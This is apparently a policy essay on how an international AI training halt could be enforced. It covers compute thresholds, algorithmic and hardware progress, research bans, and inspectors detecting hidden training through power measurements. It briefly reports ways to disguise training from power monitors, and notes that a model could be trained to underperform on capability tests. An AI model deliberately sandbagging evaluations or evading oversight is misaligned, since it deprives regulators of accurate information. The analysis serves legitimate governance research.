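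The pattern seems to have continued into 2026. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared two new open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, with OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On an index of agentic work, meaning tasks that take several steps, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 and GPT-5 at its medium setting scored 46. Gemma 4 31B beat GPT-5's low setting on a hard test of command-line work. GPT-5 has stronger settings than these, and the open models improved mostly in agentic work and reasoning. Both open models can run on a MacBook when compressed, and both are below Epoch AI's size limit for an RTX 5090.

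Larger open-weight models are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, compared with three months in its previous study. For each day, it counted back to the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than the best open one. The lag is six months if the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's. The gap in score averaged 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

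The true gap is probably wider. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers cannot practise on, and the leading companies do not always release their best models. Open models can also be too big for home use. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Tunguz (2026) lists at 2.8 trillion weights, would need about 47 RTX 5090s to hold its weights even at 4 bits each. Together those cards would be about as fast as 20 H100s, which would exceed MIRI's 16-H100 limit on unmonitored clusters. A user willing to accept very slow answers could buy fewer cards by keeping most of the weights in a PC's ordinary memory.

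Running a published model takes far less computing than training it, so a training limit does not restrict its use. A thousand-token answer from a 40-billion-weight model takes roughly 10^14 FLOP, ten billion times less than MIRI's limit of 10^24. Training the open-weight models DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 took 4.2 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, respectively.

Further gains on home computers come mostly from new small models, which someone has to train. Training Microsoft's phi-3.5-mini took 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and training Google's Gemma 2 9B took 4.3 × 10^23. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, developers could keep releasing such models freely. MIRI's draft rules would require inspectors to approve both, which could slow the spread of better models to home machines but would mean supervising many more developers.

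Barnett expects human-level AI to eventually spread the same way. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he argues that such a system, once trained, could be cheap to copy and might be small enough for consumer devices, since the human brain weighs 1.4 kg and uses only 12 watts. The brain shows that a compact machine can reach human-level intelligence, but ordinary chips may not be able to, and today's graphics cards don't have enough memory or speed.

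### How long would a price rise last?

Barnett also argues from the price trend that a hardware ban would lose its effect over time. He notes that the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban raised the cost of producing hardware by 1000%, he reasons, progress might bring that cost back to its old level in only a decade.

A 1000% increase makes hardware 11 times as expensive. If price-performance improves by a fraction *g* each year, the time to undo the increase is

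*t* = ln 11 / ln(1 + *g*)

With halving every two to three years, this comes to 7 to 10 years, so Barnett's decade is at the cautious end of the range his assumption gives. The table repeats the calculation with the other rates.

| Rate of improvement | Basis | Years to undo an 11-fold price rise |
|---|---|---|
| 49% a year (36% to 66%) | Epoch AI, data-centre chips, 2023–2025 | 6 (4.7 to 7.8) |
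| 30% a year | Rahman | 9 |
| 20% a year | Nvidia's top gaming cards at launch prices, 2020–2025 | 13 |
| 6% a year | Epoch AI, data-centre chips, 2023 to mid-2024 | 41 |

The price rise would therefore wear off sooner than Barnett said for data-centre chips, and later for gaming cards. The last row only illustrates the risk of extrapolating from a short period, since the next generation of chips ended that lull within months. The 2026 shortage made the RTX 5090 almost five times as expensive without any ban, and chip progress at 49% a year would take about four years to offset that.

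Barnett's estimate is weak in assuming that chips would keep improving at the old rate during the ban, because the MIRI draft would restrict research into better AI chips and put the factories under supervision. If that stopped progress completely, the price rise would be permanent. But the estimate leaves out algorithmic progress, which would shorten the delay. If the compute needed for a given capability also fell threefold a year, the cost of reaching it would fall about 4.5-fold a year, and an 11-fold rise in hardware prices would delay a developer by only about 19 months.

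## Would the halt itself slow these trends?

The trends measured so far come from a period of record spending. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier AI companies are deploying more capital, relative to the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that staff numbers at these companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

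A halt would end most of this growth, and a strict one would probably shrink the field, since investors would have less reason to fund research that nobody could use at full scale. But companies could still earn money from existing models and would want to make them cheaper to run.

### If research effort stopped growing

Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard economic model of research, often written as

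d*A*/d*t* = *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *R* is research effort, which combines people and computing. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the easy ones run out. When effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort and efficiency have both tripled every year, which makes λ/β about 1.

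Suppose that effort stopped growing on the day the halt began but did not shrink. With *A* set to 1 on that day, the equation gives

*A*(*t*) = (1 + λ*gt*)^(1/β)

where *g* is the old growth rate of effort, ln 3 or about 1.1. If λ and β are both 1, efficiency doubles in the first year but improves by only 10% in the tenth. The gain over ten years is 12-fold, compared with 59,000-fold on the old trend. If effort also fell to a tenth of its former level, the ten-year gain would be only twofold.

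Those figures depend on the starting rate. Anson Ho's guess for all improvements, including post-training, was tenfold a year. In that case λ/β is about 2, and ten years of constant effort would bring a gain of about 180-fold, while ten years at a tenth of that effort would bring about fivefold. Progress slows in every version. Chan and colleagues likewise expect that progress would slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers as today.

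The model is crude. Cunningham and colleagues stress that many of their inputs are very uncertain, and the equation omits sudden breakthroughs. It also treats effort as a single quantity, whereas a compute cap would restrict computing but not researchers.

### Does progress depend on large experiments?

The best evidence on what researchers could do with less computing comes from Peter Barnett's 2025 paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Peter Barnett (not Matthew Barnett) works at MIRI and helped write its draft treaty. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including the transformer itself, ways of filtering web pages and methods for spreading a training run over many chips. For each one, he added up the FLOP used in all the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware.

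Peter Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. One cap limited a researcher's total operations to the compute used to train GPT-2, and another limited the researcher's hardware to eight H100s. Either would still have allowed about half of the innovations, and he concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

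The MIRI limits would have stopped even fewer. None of the 36 innovations used as much as 10^24 FLOP, and 24 used less than 10^22, below which the draft requires no approval. Those are totals for whole papers, while the draft's limits apply to each training run, so more than 24 would probably have needed no approval. The limit on clusters would have mattered more. It is 16 H100s, which MIRI notes is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university lab. Six of the innovations needed far more than that, but these were mostly methods for coordinating large numbers of chips, and such methods are less useful when nobody may do large training runs.

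The study understates how much computing the research used. It counts only published experiments, so it misses failed attempts and much of the later testing at larger scale. It also leaves out post-training and anything that closed companies kept to themselves. However, Peter Barnett expects that researchers short of computing would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. The FLOP used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might then slow progress.

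A cap that allows half of the innovations would not necessarily allow half of the progress. The transformer took only 4 × 10^19 FLOP to develop, on one machine less than a tenth as fast as an H100, but Gundlach and colleagues showed that most of its benefit appears only in large training runs. They suggest that growth in compute, about 4.1-fold a year for notable models, may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms. Under a cap, someone could still invent a similar innovation on a small machine, but nobody could legally use it at the scale where it helps most.

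Cunningham and colleagues compare two formulas for capability *C*, given algorithmic efficiency *A* and training compute *T*. If *C* = *A* × *T*, better algorithms can make up for any shortage of compute. If *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, which they offer as an extreme case, better algorithms stop helping once *A* reaches *T*, so capability under a fixed compute cap can never exceed *T*². They consider Gundlach and colleagues' evidence conclusive against the first formula. But they also point out that developers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they were scaling up. Developers had little reason to look for algorithms that work best on small machines, and a halt would give them one.

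### Can researchers make up for missing computing?

About 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If researchers can replace some of those experiments with more careful thought, a compute cap would do little to slow them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff, which measures how readily a company replaces one with the other when their relative prices change. An elasticity above 1 means that compute and staff can replace each other, while one near 0 means that a company needs both.

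Whitfill and Wu's answer depended on how they defined the computing input. As chips became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used much more compute per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. But frontier models also grew, so near-frontier experiments became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of such experiments a company could run, instead of raw compute, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also had only 27 observations and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, which the 90% estimate for OpenAI contradicts, so their results cannot settle the matter.

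Even the pessimistic result might not apply to a halt. Companies needed more and more compute for experiments because the frontier kept moving. A cap on the size of training runs would hold the frontier still, so near-frontier experiments would get cheaper every year. They would also finish sooner, since a data centre that needs four months for a run of 10^27 FLOP could do one of 10^24 FLOP in about three hours. To slow research through computing alone, governments would have to limit the total computing each developer uses. Peter Barnett's caps do this, for example with a budget of 10^21 FLOP a month, but most of the proposed treaties limit individual runs.

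### AI systems as researchers

A halt that let existing models keep running would leave researchers with capable assistants. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's models completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. They calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single frontier developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

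Better models could then find better algorithms, which would make still better models. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this feedback loop would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. That figure is very likely too high, and even so it works out at about 9% a point. Chan and colleagues agree that the threshold has not been reached but think newer systems are approaching it.

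Under a halt the loop would be weaker, because developers could not add training compute and, under MIRI's draft, could use only approved methods in monitored runs. But the assistants would still partly make up for lost staff. If the fourfold gain were real and applied to all research, a company that lost nine-tenths of its researchers would still have 40% of its former research effort. The work that AI does best, such as making existing models run faster, also tends to need little computing to test, so it would suit researchers with small machines. Cunningham and colleagues add that these gains may run out quickly.

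Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running. The 2026 figures make that less certain. Scher and colleagues accept that if models could automate much of AI development before a halt, governments would have to control how people ran them as well as how they trained them. A later halt would therefore slow research less, or need much more intrusive rules to slow it as much.

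### The case for banning research

Scher and colleagues want a research ban because a cap on training would still let developers build more capable AI with better algorithms. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea but give three reasons for doing it in this case.

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research mainly because the compute required keeps falling. If it falls threefold a year, inspectors have to find clusters a third as large each year to provide the same protection. Left alone, the trend would eventually make widespread consumer computers dangerous, and watching data centres would no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues do not know whether governments could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be morally wrong to try. They see restricting a small group of researchers as the way to avoid controlling everyone's PC.

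They also worry about sudden jumps. A steady threefold fall would give governments plenty of warning that the limits were becoming unsafe, but a discovery as large as the transformer might give almost none. Methods that got much more out of running or fine-tuning existing models would be especially dangerous because people could apply them to models they already have.

Finally, an approach other than deep learning (the neural-network methods behind current AI) might start to work. Scher and colleagues' examples include brain-inspired designs and genetic algorithms. These would probably need far less computing, so a FLOP limit might not cover them.

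By slowing research, the halt would probably keep the yearly fall well below threefold. That weakens the first of these arguments, but it weakens the other two much less. Peter Barnett's data show that a small team can make a major discovery with little computing, and a cap would not prevent that.

### What the ban would cover

Article VIII of the MIRI draft would restrict four kinds of research:

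- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- decentralised training, and any training method designed to get round the limits
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips and their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would sort this research into work allowed under supervision and banned work. States would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching, publishing or supervising banned work. The office could revise these categories as the technology changed. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

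That exemption would be hard to apply. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both split words into smaller pieces using byte-pair encoding, a method that came from a 2015 university paper on machine translation. An official reading that paper at the time would have had little reason to see it as a step towards general AI.

Scher and colleagues argue that a ban is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, based on the contributors listed on papers and model announcements, with an allowance for companies that publish no lists. They think only hundreds of people are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions know the basics.

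The low figure is about right for building today's frontier models, which takes experience with very large clusters. It is probably too low for small-scale research. Universities produced 7 of the 36 innovations on Peter Barnett's list, and the 36 came from at least seven countries. A ban that covered only the big companies, or only the United States and China, would have missed some of those innovations.

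Even so, a ban would probably slow research a lot. Companies produced the other 29 innovations, and most companies obey the law. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with funding and publication, because most researchers want to keep their jobs and good standing. Without publication, researchers in one country could no longer build on results from another. The ban would work less well against a government that secretly supported a small team, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware might escape notice. The ban would also raise free-speech objections in some countries.

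Existing methods could also leak during a halt, even if nobody discovered anything new. Closed companies have methods they have never published, and a halt could put many of the people who know them out of work. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent from 1994, when the International Science and Technology Center began supporting former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

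### Chips are easier to stop

Governments would find it easier to slow progress in chips than in algorithms. Anyone with a computer can try out a new algorithm, but only a handful of interdependent companies can make advanced chips. Scher and colleagues count about 900,000 employees at the most relevant firms, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial researchers. They suggest watching the companies instead of the individuals, because a small group that broke away could not build a chip factory.

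A halt would take time to slow these trends. Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements go through manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Better chips already in development could therefore keep arriving for some time unless governments also stopped their production.

Ordinary electronics are harder to deal with because phones, laptops and games consoles also use advanced chips, often from the same factories, and their buyers would still want faster ones. A strict ban on better manufacturing would hold back all of these products, while a ban limited to AI chip designs would let manufacturing improve, which would benefit gaming cards. Scher and colleagues would restrict consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently only if it threatened to make the halt impossible to verify. Otherwise, gaming cards could keep improving, though perhaps more slowly if Nvidia no longer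 had new AI designs to borrow from.

### What rate would remain?

Nobody has measured progress under a halt, so the ranges below are a judgement. They are averages over the first ten years and apply only to abilities that no model has yet, because the cost of matching existing models would probably fall faster.

| Type of halt | Yearly fall in compute needed | Yearly gain in speed per dollar, consumer hardware |
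|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs, research stays legal | 1.3- to 2.5-fold, most likely about 1.7 | 10% to 25% |
| Cap plus a well-enforced ban on AI and chip research | 1.05- to 1.4-fold, most likely about 1.2 | 0% to 20% |

With research still legal, the low estimate is about 1.3-fold a year, or 12-fold in ten years, which matches the economic model with constant effort. The high estimate is 2.5-fold a year, the rate for pre-training at frontier scale that Cunningham and colleagues take from Gundlach and colleagues. The same source gives 1.5-fold at small scale, close to the 1.57-fold and 1.7-fold in the two experiments that retrained models from scratch. The central estimate is at the top of this 1.5- to 1.7-fold range because AI assistants and new interest in small machines would both push the rate up.

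If a ban cuts research effort by nine-tenths, the economic model gives growth of 1.08-fold to 1.17-fold a year. The range goes higher than that to allow for secret work, leaks and AI assistance. It assumes that nearly all countries with capable researchers enforce the ban. If one large country did not, the first row would be the better guide.

The hardware ranges start from the 20% a year by which top gaming cards improved between 2020 and 2025, and they exclude temporary price swings such as the 2026 memory shortage. None of the ranges allows for a major breakthrough. Another discovery as large as the transformer, which brought a 7.2-fold gain, would equal almost four years of progress at 1.7-fold a year, or eleven years at 1.2-fold.

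## How quickly would the thresholds have to tighten?

As better methods shrink dangerous training runs, a limit on training compute has to shrink at the same rate. Let *T*(0) be a threshold that is low enough on the day a halt begins, and *a*, as before, the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year. After *t* years, the threshold that gives the same protection is

*T*(*t*) = *T*(0) / *a*^*t*

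If algorithms kept improving at the old rate of threefold a year, the ban threshold in MIRI's draft would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in just over four years. At 1.7-fold a year, the most likely rate if research stays legal, that would take almost nine years. At 1.2-fold, the most likely rate under a well-enforced research ban, it would take 25 years.

The monitoring threshold would also have to fall, from 10^22 to 10^20 FLOP over the same period. An RTX 5090 gaming card running at half its peak speed needs about a year and a half to perform 10^22 FLOP, but only five and a half days for 10^20. Scher and colleagues chose 10^22 partly so that hobbyists would not cross the threshold by accident, and many hobbyists would accidentally cross one set at 10^20.

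### From operations to chips

Inspectors cannot see from outside how many operations a training run uses, but they can count chips. That is why the draft combines its thresholds with a limit on unmonitored clusters. The two are connected by a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of capacity in use × time

Sixteen H100s at about 10^15 FLOP/s each, running at half capacity, perform about 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s. They reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^24 in about four years. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, one week and two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast. Their draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer could not avoid a threshold by using less precise numbers.

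The cluster limit slows a violator down but does not make a large run impossible. In one year, 16 H100s can perform about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter of the prohibited amount.

### How long would a limit of 16 H100s last?

Suppose that 16 H100s have just become enough to train something dangerous. If better methods cut the computing power needed by a factor of *a* each year, a single H100 will be enough after ln 16 / ln *a* years. A consumer PC with a third of an H100's speed will be enough after ln 48 / ln *a* years, and one with a tenth after ln 160 / ln *a* years.

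| Yearly fall in compute needed (*a*) | Years until one H100 is enough | Years until a consumer PC is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 29 | 41 to 53 |
| 1.2-fold | 15 | 21 to 28 |
| 1.3-fold | 10.6 | 15 to 19 |
| 1.7-fold | 5.2 | 7.3 to 9.6 |
| 3-fold | 2.5 | 3.5 to 4.6 |
| 6-fold | 1.5 | 2.2 to 2.8 |
| 16-fold | 1.0 | 1.4 to 1.8 |

The 6-fold and 16-fold rows come from estimates made while the industry was growing fast, and the 16-fold rate applies only to matching existing models. Scher and colleagues say their limit might have to drop to 8 H100-equivalents. Halving the limit would offset less than eight months of progress at threefold a year, or almost four years at 1.2-fold.

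The table starts on the day when 16 H100s are first enough to train a dangerous model, and that day may be some way off. Scher and colleagues write that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared innocuous. How long the original limit would remain adequate depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs when the halt starts. The next table assumes that a violator runs 16 H100s for one year.

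| Compute a dangerous model needs at the start | Years the limit holds at 3-fold | At 1.7-fold | At 1.2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.3 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.4 | 7.0 | 20 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 5.5 | 11 | 33 |

Adding the times in the two tables gives the total time before consumer PCs become a problem. If a dangerous model initially needs 10^26 FLOP, the total is 9 to 10 years at threefold progress, 19 to 21 years at 1.7-fold and more than half a century at 1.2-fold. If it needs only 10^24 FLOP, the 1.7-fold figure drops to 10 to 12 years. The warning in Persuasion that the necessary resources could become too small to monitor within a few years is plausible only if progress stays near its old rate and a dangerous model initially needs only about 10^24 FLOP.

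These totals assume that PCs don't improve. If a PC of a given price became 20% faster every year, the wait in the first table would shrink from 21–28 years to 11–14 with algorithmic progress of 1.2-fold a year, but only from 3.5–4.6 years to 3–4 with threefold progress. Faster consumer hardware therefore matters most when a research ban is working, because little else is then weakening the limit.

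### What the arithmetic leaves out

The starting threshold is the least certain number, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Abilities do not always improve smoothly with scale. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests score answers. A regulator still has to worry about them, because a model that completes a task is more dangerous than one that nearly does.

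Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, concludes that there is no clear "point of no return", and that governments may recognise one only after they have passed it. He recommends acting early, and thinks that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. The estimates in the second table are less pessimistic, but they cover only when 16 H100s become enough for a dangerous model. AI can keep progressing under a limit for years before then.

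A sudden discovery would make the schedule too slow. If someone found an improvement as large as the transformer's 7.2-fold gain, the safe cluster size would immediately drop from 16 H100s to about two. Smaller jumps would be easier to absorb, especially if the initial limit included a margin.

Physical or mathematical limits might stop the fall in required compute. Matthew Barnett's figure for human-level AI was about 10^24 FLOP. If that were a floor, one H100 at half capacity would need 64 years to finish the run, and a gaming PC almost two centuries, so preventing that kind of training would not require controlling single machines. If the floor were 10^22 FLOP, the same H100 would need less than eight months and the fastest gaming PCs under two years. The brain comparison is too weak to rule out the lower figure. However, small runs seem to benefit less from new methods than large ones,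 so *a* would probably decline as the limit went down.

The tables also count only chip speed, although small memory and slow links limit gaming cards too. Peter Barnett mentions capping the memory of unmonitored clusters as one way to counter people who spread a training run over several small sites. Such a cap might let regulators keep the number of permitted chips unchanged for longer, but they would still have to lower that number if distributed training improved enough.

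Finally, the formula covers only training, but models can also gain ability by running for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that all depend on training compute and none imposes a duty on inference. Peter Barnett thinks dangerous amounts of inference might need so much hardware that only monitored clusters could supply it. If unmonitored hardware is enough, governments would have to monitor how people run models, and lowering the training threshold would not help.

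### Who would revise the limit?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that as computing becomes more efficient, the amount under monitoring must either grow or be large from the start. It does not settle who should decide. Scher and colleagues give the task to a technical body and let its Director-General change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. An emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's initial members are the United States and China, and either can veto the change.

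The technical body would find out what a given amount of compute can achieve by testing models trained legally between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would also watch for new prompting methods that get better results from old models. Testing legal models is sensible because inspectors can examine them, but it would miss methods that a violator kept secret.

If owners of newly covered clusters got the same 120 days to move them that the draft allows at the start, an emergency cut could lapse three months before they had to comply. A country with many small clusters would also have a reason to veto a cut, which would restore the old limit.

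Over the three years between regular reviews, an unchanged threshold would become 27 times too high if it needed to tighten threefold a year, 5 times too high at 1.7-fold a year and 1.7 times too high at 1.2-fold. A conference every three years could therefore manage the limit if a research ban succeeded, but without a successful ban the technical body would have to adjust it between meetings. Scher and colleagues accept that reviews may need to be more frequent.

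Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a regular panel of experts with the power to change limits quickly. The panel would lower the threshold whenever a model matched an earlier score with less compute. They want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. A developer who wanted the threshold to stay high would also have an incentive to train a model to do badly on the tests. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* raises this risk for any rule based on test scores.

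The article also describes how Congress could speed up American rule-making by letting an agency put a new threshold into effect before collecting public comments. That would shorten the delay within the United States, but two governments would still have to agree on an international limit.

### Automatic cuts and adjusted compute

Governments could avoid repeated negotiations by writing the cuts into the treaty. A rolling threshold might fall by a fixed percentage every year unless both sides agreed to stop the cuts. Either side's veto would then keep the threshold falling instead of freezing it, and owners would know years ahead when they had to register or give up a cluster.

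The drawback is that governments must guess the rate of progress. If they planned for 1.7-fold progress a year and it ran at 2.5-fold, the limit would be about seven times too high after five years. If progress were slower than planned, they would be restricting harmless machines. The guess would also be political, since a faster schedule would affect universities and small companies sooner.

An efficiency-adjusted threshold would follow actual progress. Instead of counting raw operations, inspectors would count "effective compute", which credits a run with the improvement in methods since a reference year:

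effective compute = FLOP used × (efficiency now / efficiency in the reference year)

The limit could stay at, say, 10^24 FLOP of 2025-level compute, much as a government adjusts a sum of money for inflation. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that there is no agreed way to calculate the adjustment. It requires choosing a measure of performance, and estimates of progress depend heavily on that choice. At the rates Peter Barnett cites, which range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, a limit of 10^24 would fall to between about 4 × 10^22 and 5 × 10^18 raw FLOP after three years.

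Complicated rules are also harder to enforce. A meter on a chip can count operations, but it cannot measure how good the training code is. Inspectors would have to judge the code of every run, and developers could dispute each judgement. A government that only wants reports from the most powerful developers can use a simple compute threshold, because it only needs to follow the frontier. A halt has to keep AI below a fixed level of capability, so its threshold has to account for better algorithms in some way. The simplest workable version is probably a plain FLOP limit that falls on a published schedule, with emergency cuts for sudden discoveries.

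### Thresholds in existing law

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple rule for choosing which companies get more scrutiny. Existing laws use compute thresholds this way. They require developers above the threshold to file reports, run tests or publish safety plans, but do not prohibit training.

| Rule | Threshold | Who may change it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
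| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked in 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 and more than $100 million of compute | A new state agency division | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology from 2027 | In force |

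New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also starts at 10^26 FLOP. The European Commission has the strongest power to adjust its threshold, which it can raise or lower through delegated acts, without a new law. It can also apply its rules to a single model, whatever its training compute, if the model's abilities match those of models above the threshold. A halt could adopt this second power to stop a dangerous type of run without lowering the limit for everyone.

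No government appears to have lowered a general training threshold so far. Of the two American rules written to give an agency that power, one was revoked and the other was vetoed. Lowering California's threshold now requires a vote of the legislature, which would be slow for a limit that might have to fall every year.

Reporting laws also create pressure to raise thresholds. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and more than 200 had by the time of writing. A fixed threshold covers more developers each year, including some with little money, so regulators have reason to raise it. SB 1047 dealt with this by adding its $100 million cost test. At Matthew Barnett's 2023 price of $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million, and as prices fell, runs of that size would have dropped out of the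 law. A cost test makes sense for sparing small companies, but in a halt it would exempt the runs that cheaper computing had made widely affordable.

### Is compute the right thing to measure?

Critics of compute thresholds doubt that any number of operations is a reliable proxy for danger. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* attributes the popularity of compute thresholds to administrative convenience, because they make AI legible to the state, which can then monitor large models and leave small ones alone.

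Later work has made the objection more specific. *Beyond Training* lists four techniques, taken from Pistillo and Villalobos, that let a developer build a frontier-level model below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model that someone has already trained, and using more compute for inference. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimates that improvements after pre-training can have the same effect as using 5 to 30 times as much training compute.

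Scher and colleagues close part of this gap by prohibiting post-training above 10^23 FLOP. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. Fine-tuning a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would therefore usually take less than 10^22 FLOP, and the developer would need no approval. The EU rule adds up the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, which makes it harder to split a run into small parts. But the rule does not help when the original model is already public and somebody else did most of the training.

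Narrow models are a separate problem because they can be dangerous with very little compute, which is why the American executive order set its biological threshold a thousand times lower than its general one. MegaSyn, for example, is a drug design program that designed tens of thousands of toxic molecules in under six hours after researchers changed its goal from avoiding toxicity to seeking it. Some of the molecules were known chemical agents, and others looked at least as deadly. A general limit would have to fall very far to cover such models, and would then restrict a great deal of harmless work. Separate limits for models trained on biological data would be more practical, though inspectors would have trouble checking how much of a training set was biological.

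Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these points and argue for a limited role. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats a threshold as a filter that selects models for closer examination. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler took a similar position in 2024. Compute suits this purpose partly because an inspector can still check it after training. Tests of a model's abilities come closer to measuring danger, but they cost more and lack common standards.

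This defence supports the monitored range in the MIRI draft better than the ranges above and below it. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, compute only determines which runs inspectors review, and they can refuse a dangerous one. Above 10^24, all runs are banned, which will stop some harmless models, though a low limit errs on the side of caution. Below 10^22, or on fewer than 16 H100s, nobody checks. Hooker's criticism is strongest there, because any mistake about the link between compute and danger goes unnoticed until someone has trained the model.

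## How small a facility can inspectors still find?

MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents works only if inspectors can find the clusters that exceed it. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that enforcement fails for sites smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, 625 times the MIRI limit. Above that size, satellites can find most data centres whose owners are not trying to hide them. Smaller sites soon become hard to tell apart from other buildings.

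Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. For each of three tasks (keeping monitored sites compliant, tracking new chips and finding hidden capacity), they look for an enforcement breaking point, the facility size below which a measure stops working. They also sorted the policies in eight published proposals by task and found that the proposals focus mostly on monitored sites. The proposals by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues include no measures for finding hidden capacity, although that is the task most likely to fail.

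### Monitored sites and new chips

At a monitored site, inspectors know where every chip is. Koopmanschap and Barten would give them continuous access, cameras, and measurements of power use and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared job and check whether the result matches. If they could not tell what a chip was doing, they could switch it off or, as a last resort, shut down the site. A falling threshold does not make this harder for any given chip, because inspectors watch each one.

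Recent experiments suggest that inspectors could rely heavily on power measurements to detect AI training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre's power use and looked for the regular rhythm that training produces. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight ways they tried to disguise training, only one worked. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but they still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small tests, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute.

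*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current that real GPUs drew. A detector trained only on permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training. The detector can miss hidden training if the recordings it learned from are corrupt, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording. Neither experiment measured a whole working data centre, and an operator with years to prepare might find a better way to disguise prohibited training.

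Inspectors would need methods like these because most of the proposed halts would let chips keep running existing models. A reader replying to *Is a pause enforceable?*, the online summary of Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, points out that permitting inference makes monitoring harder. It is easy to check that a chip is off, but harder to check that a busy chip is doing only what its owner declared.

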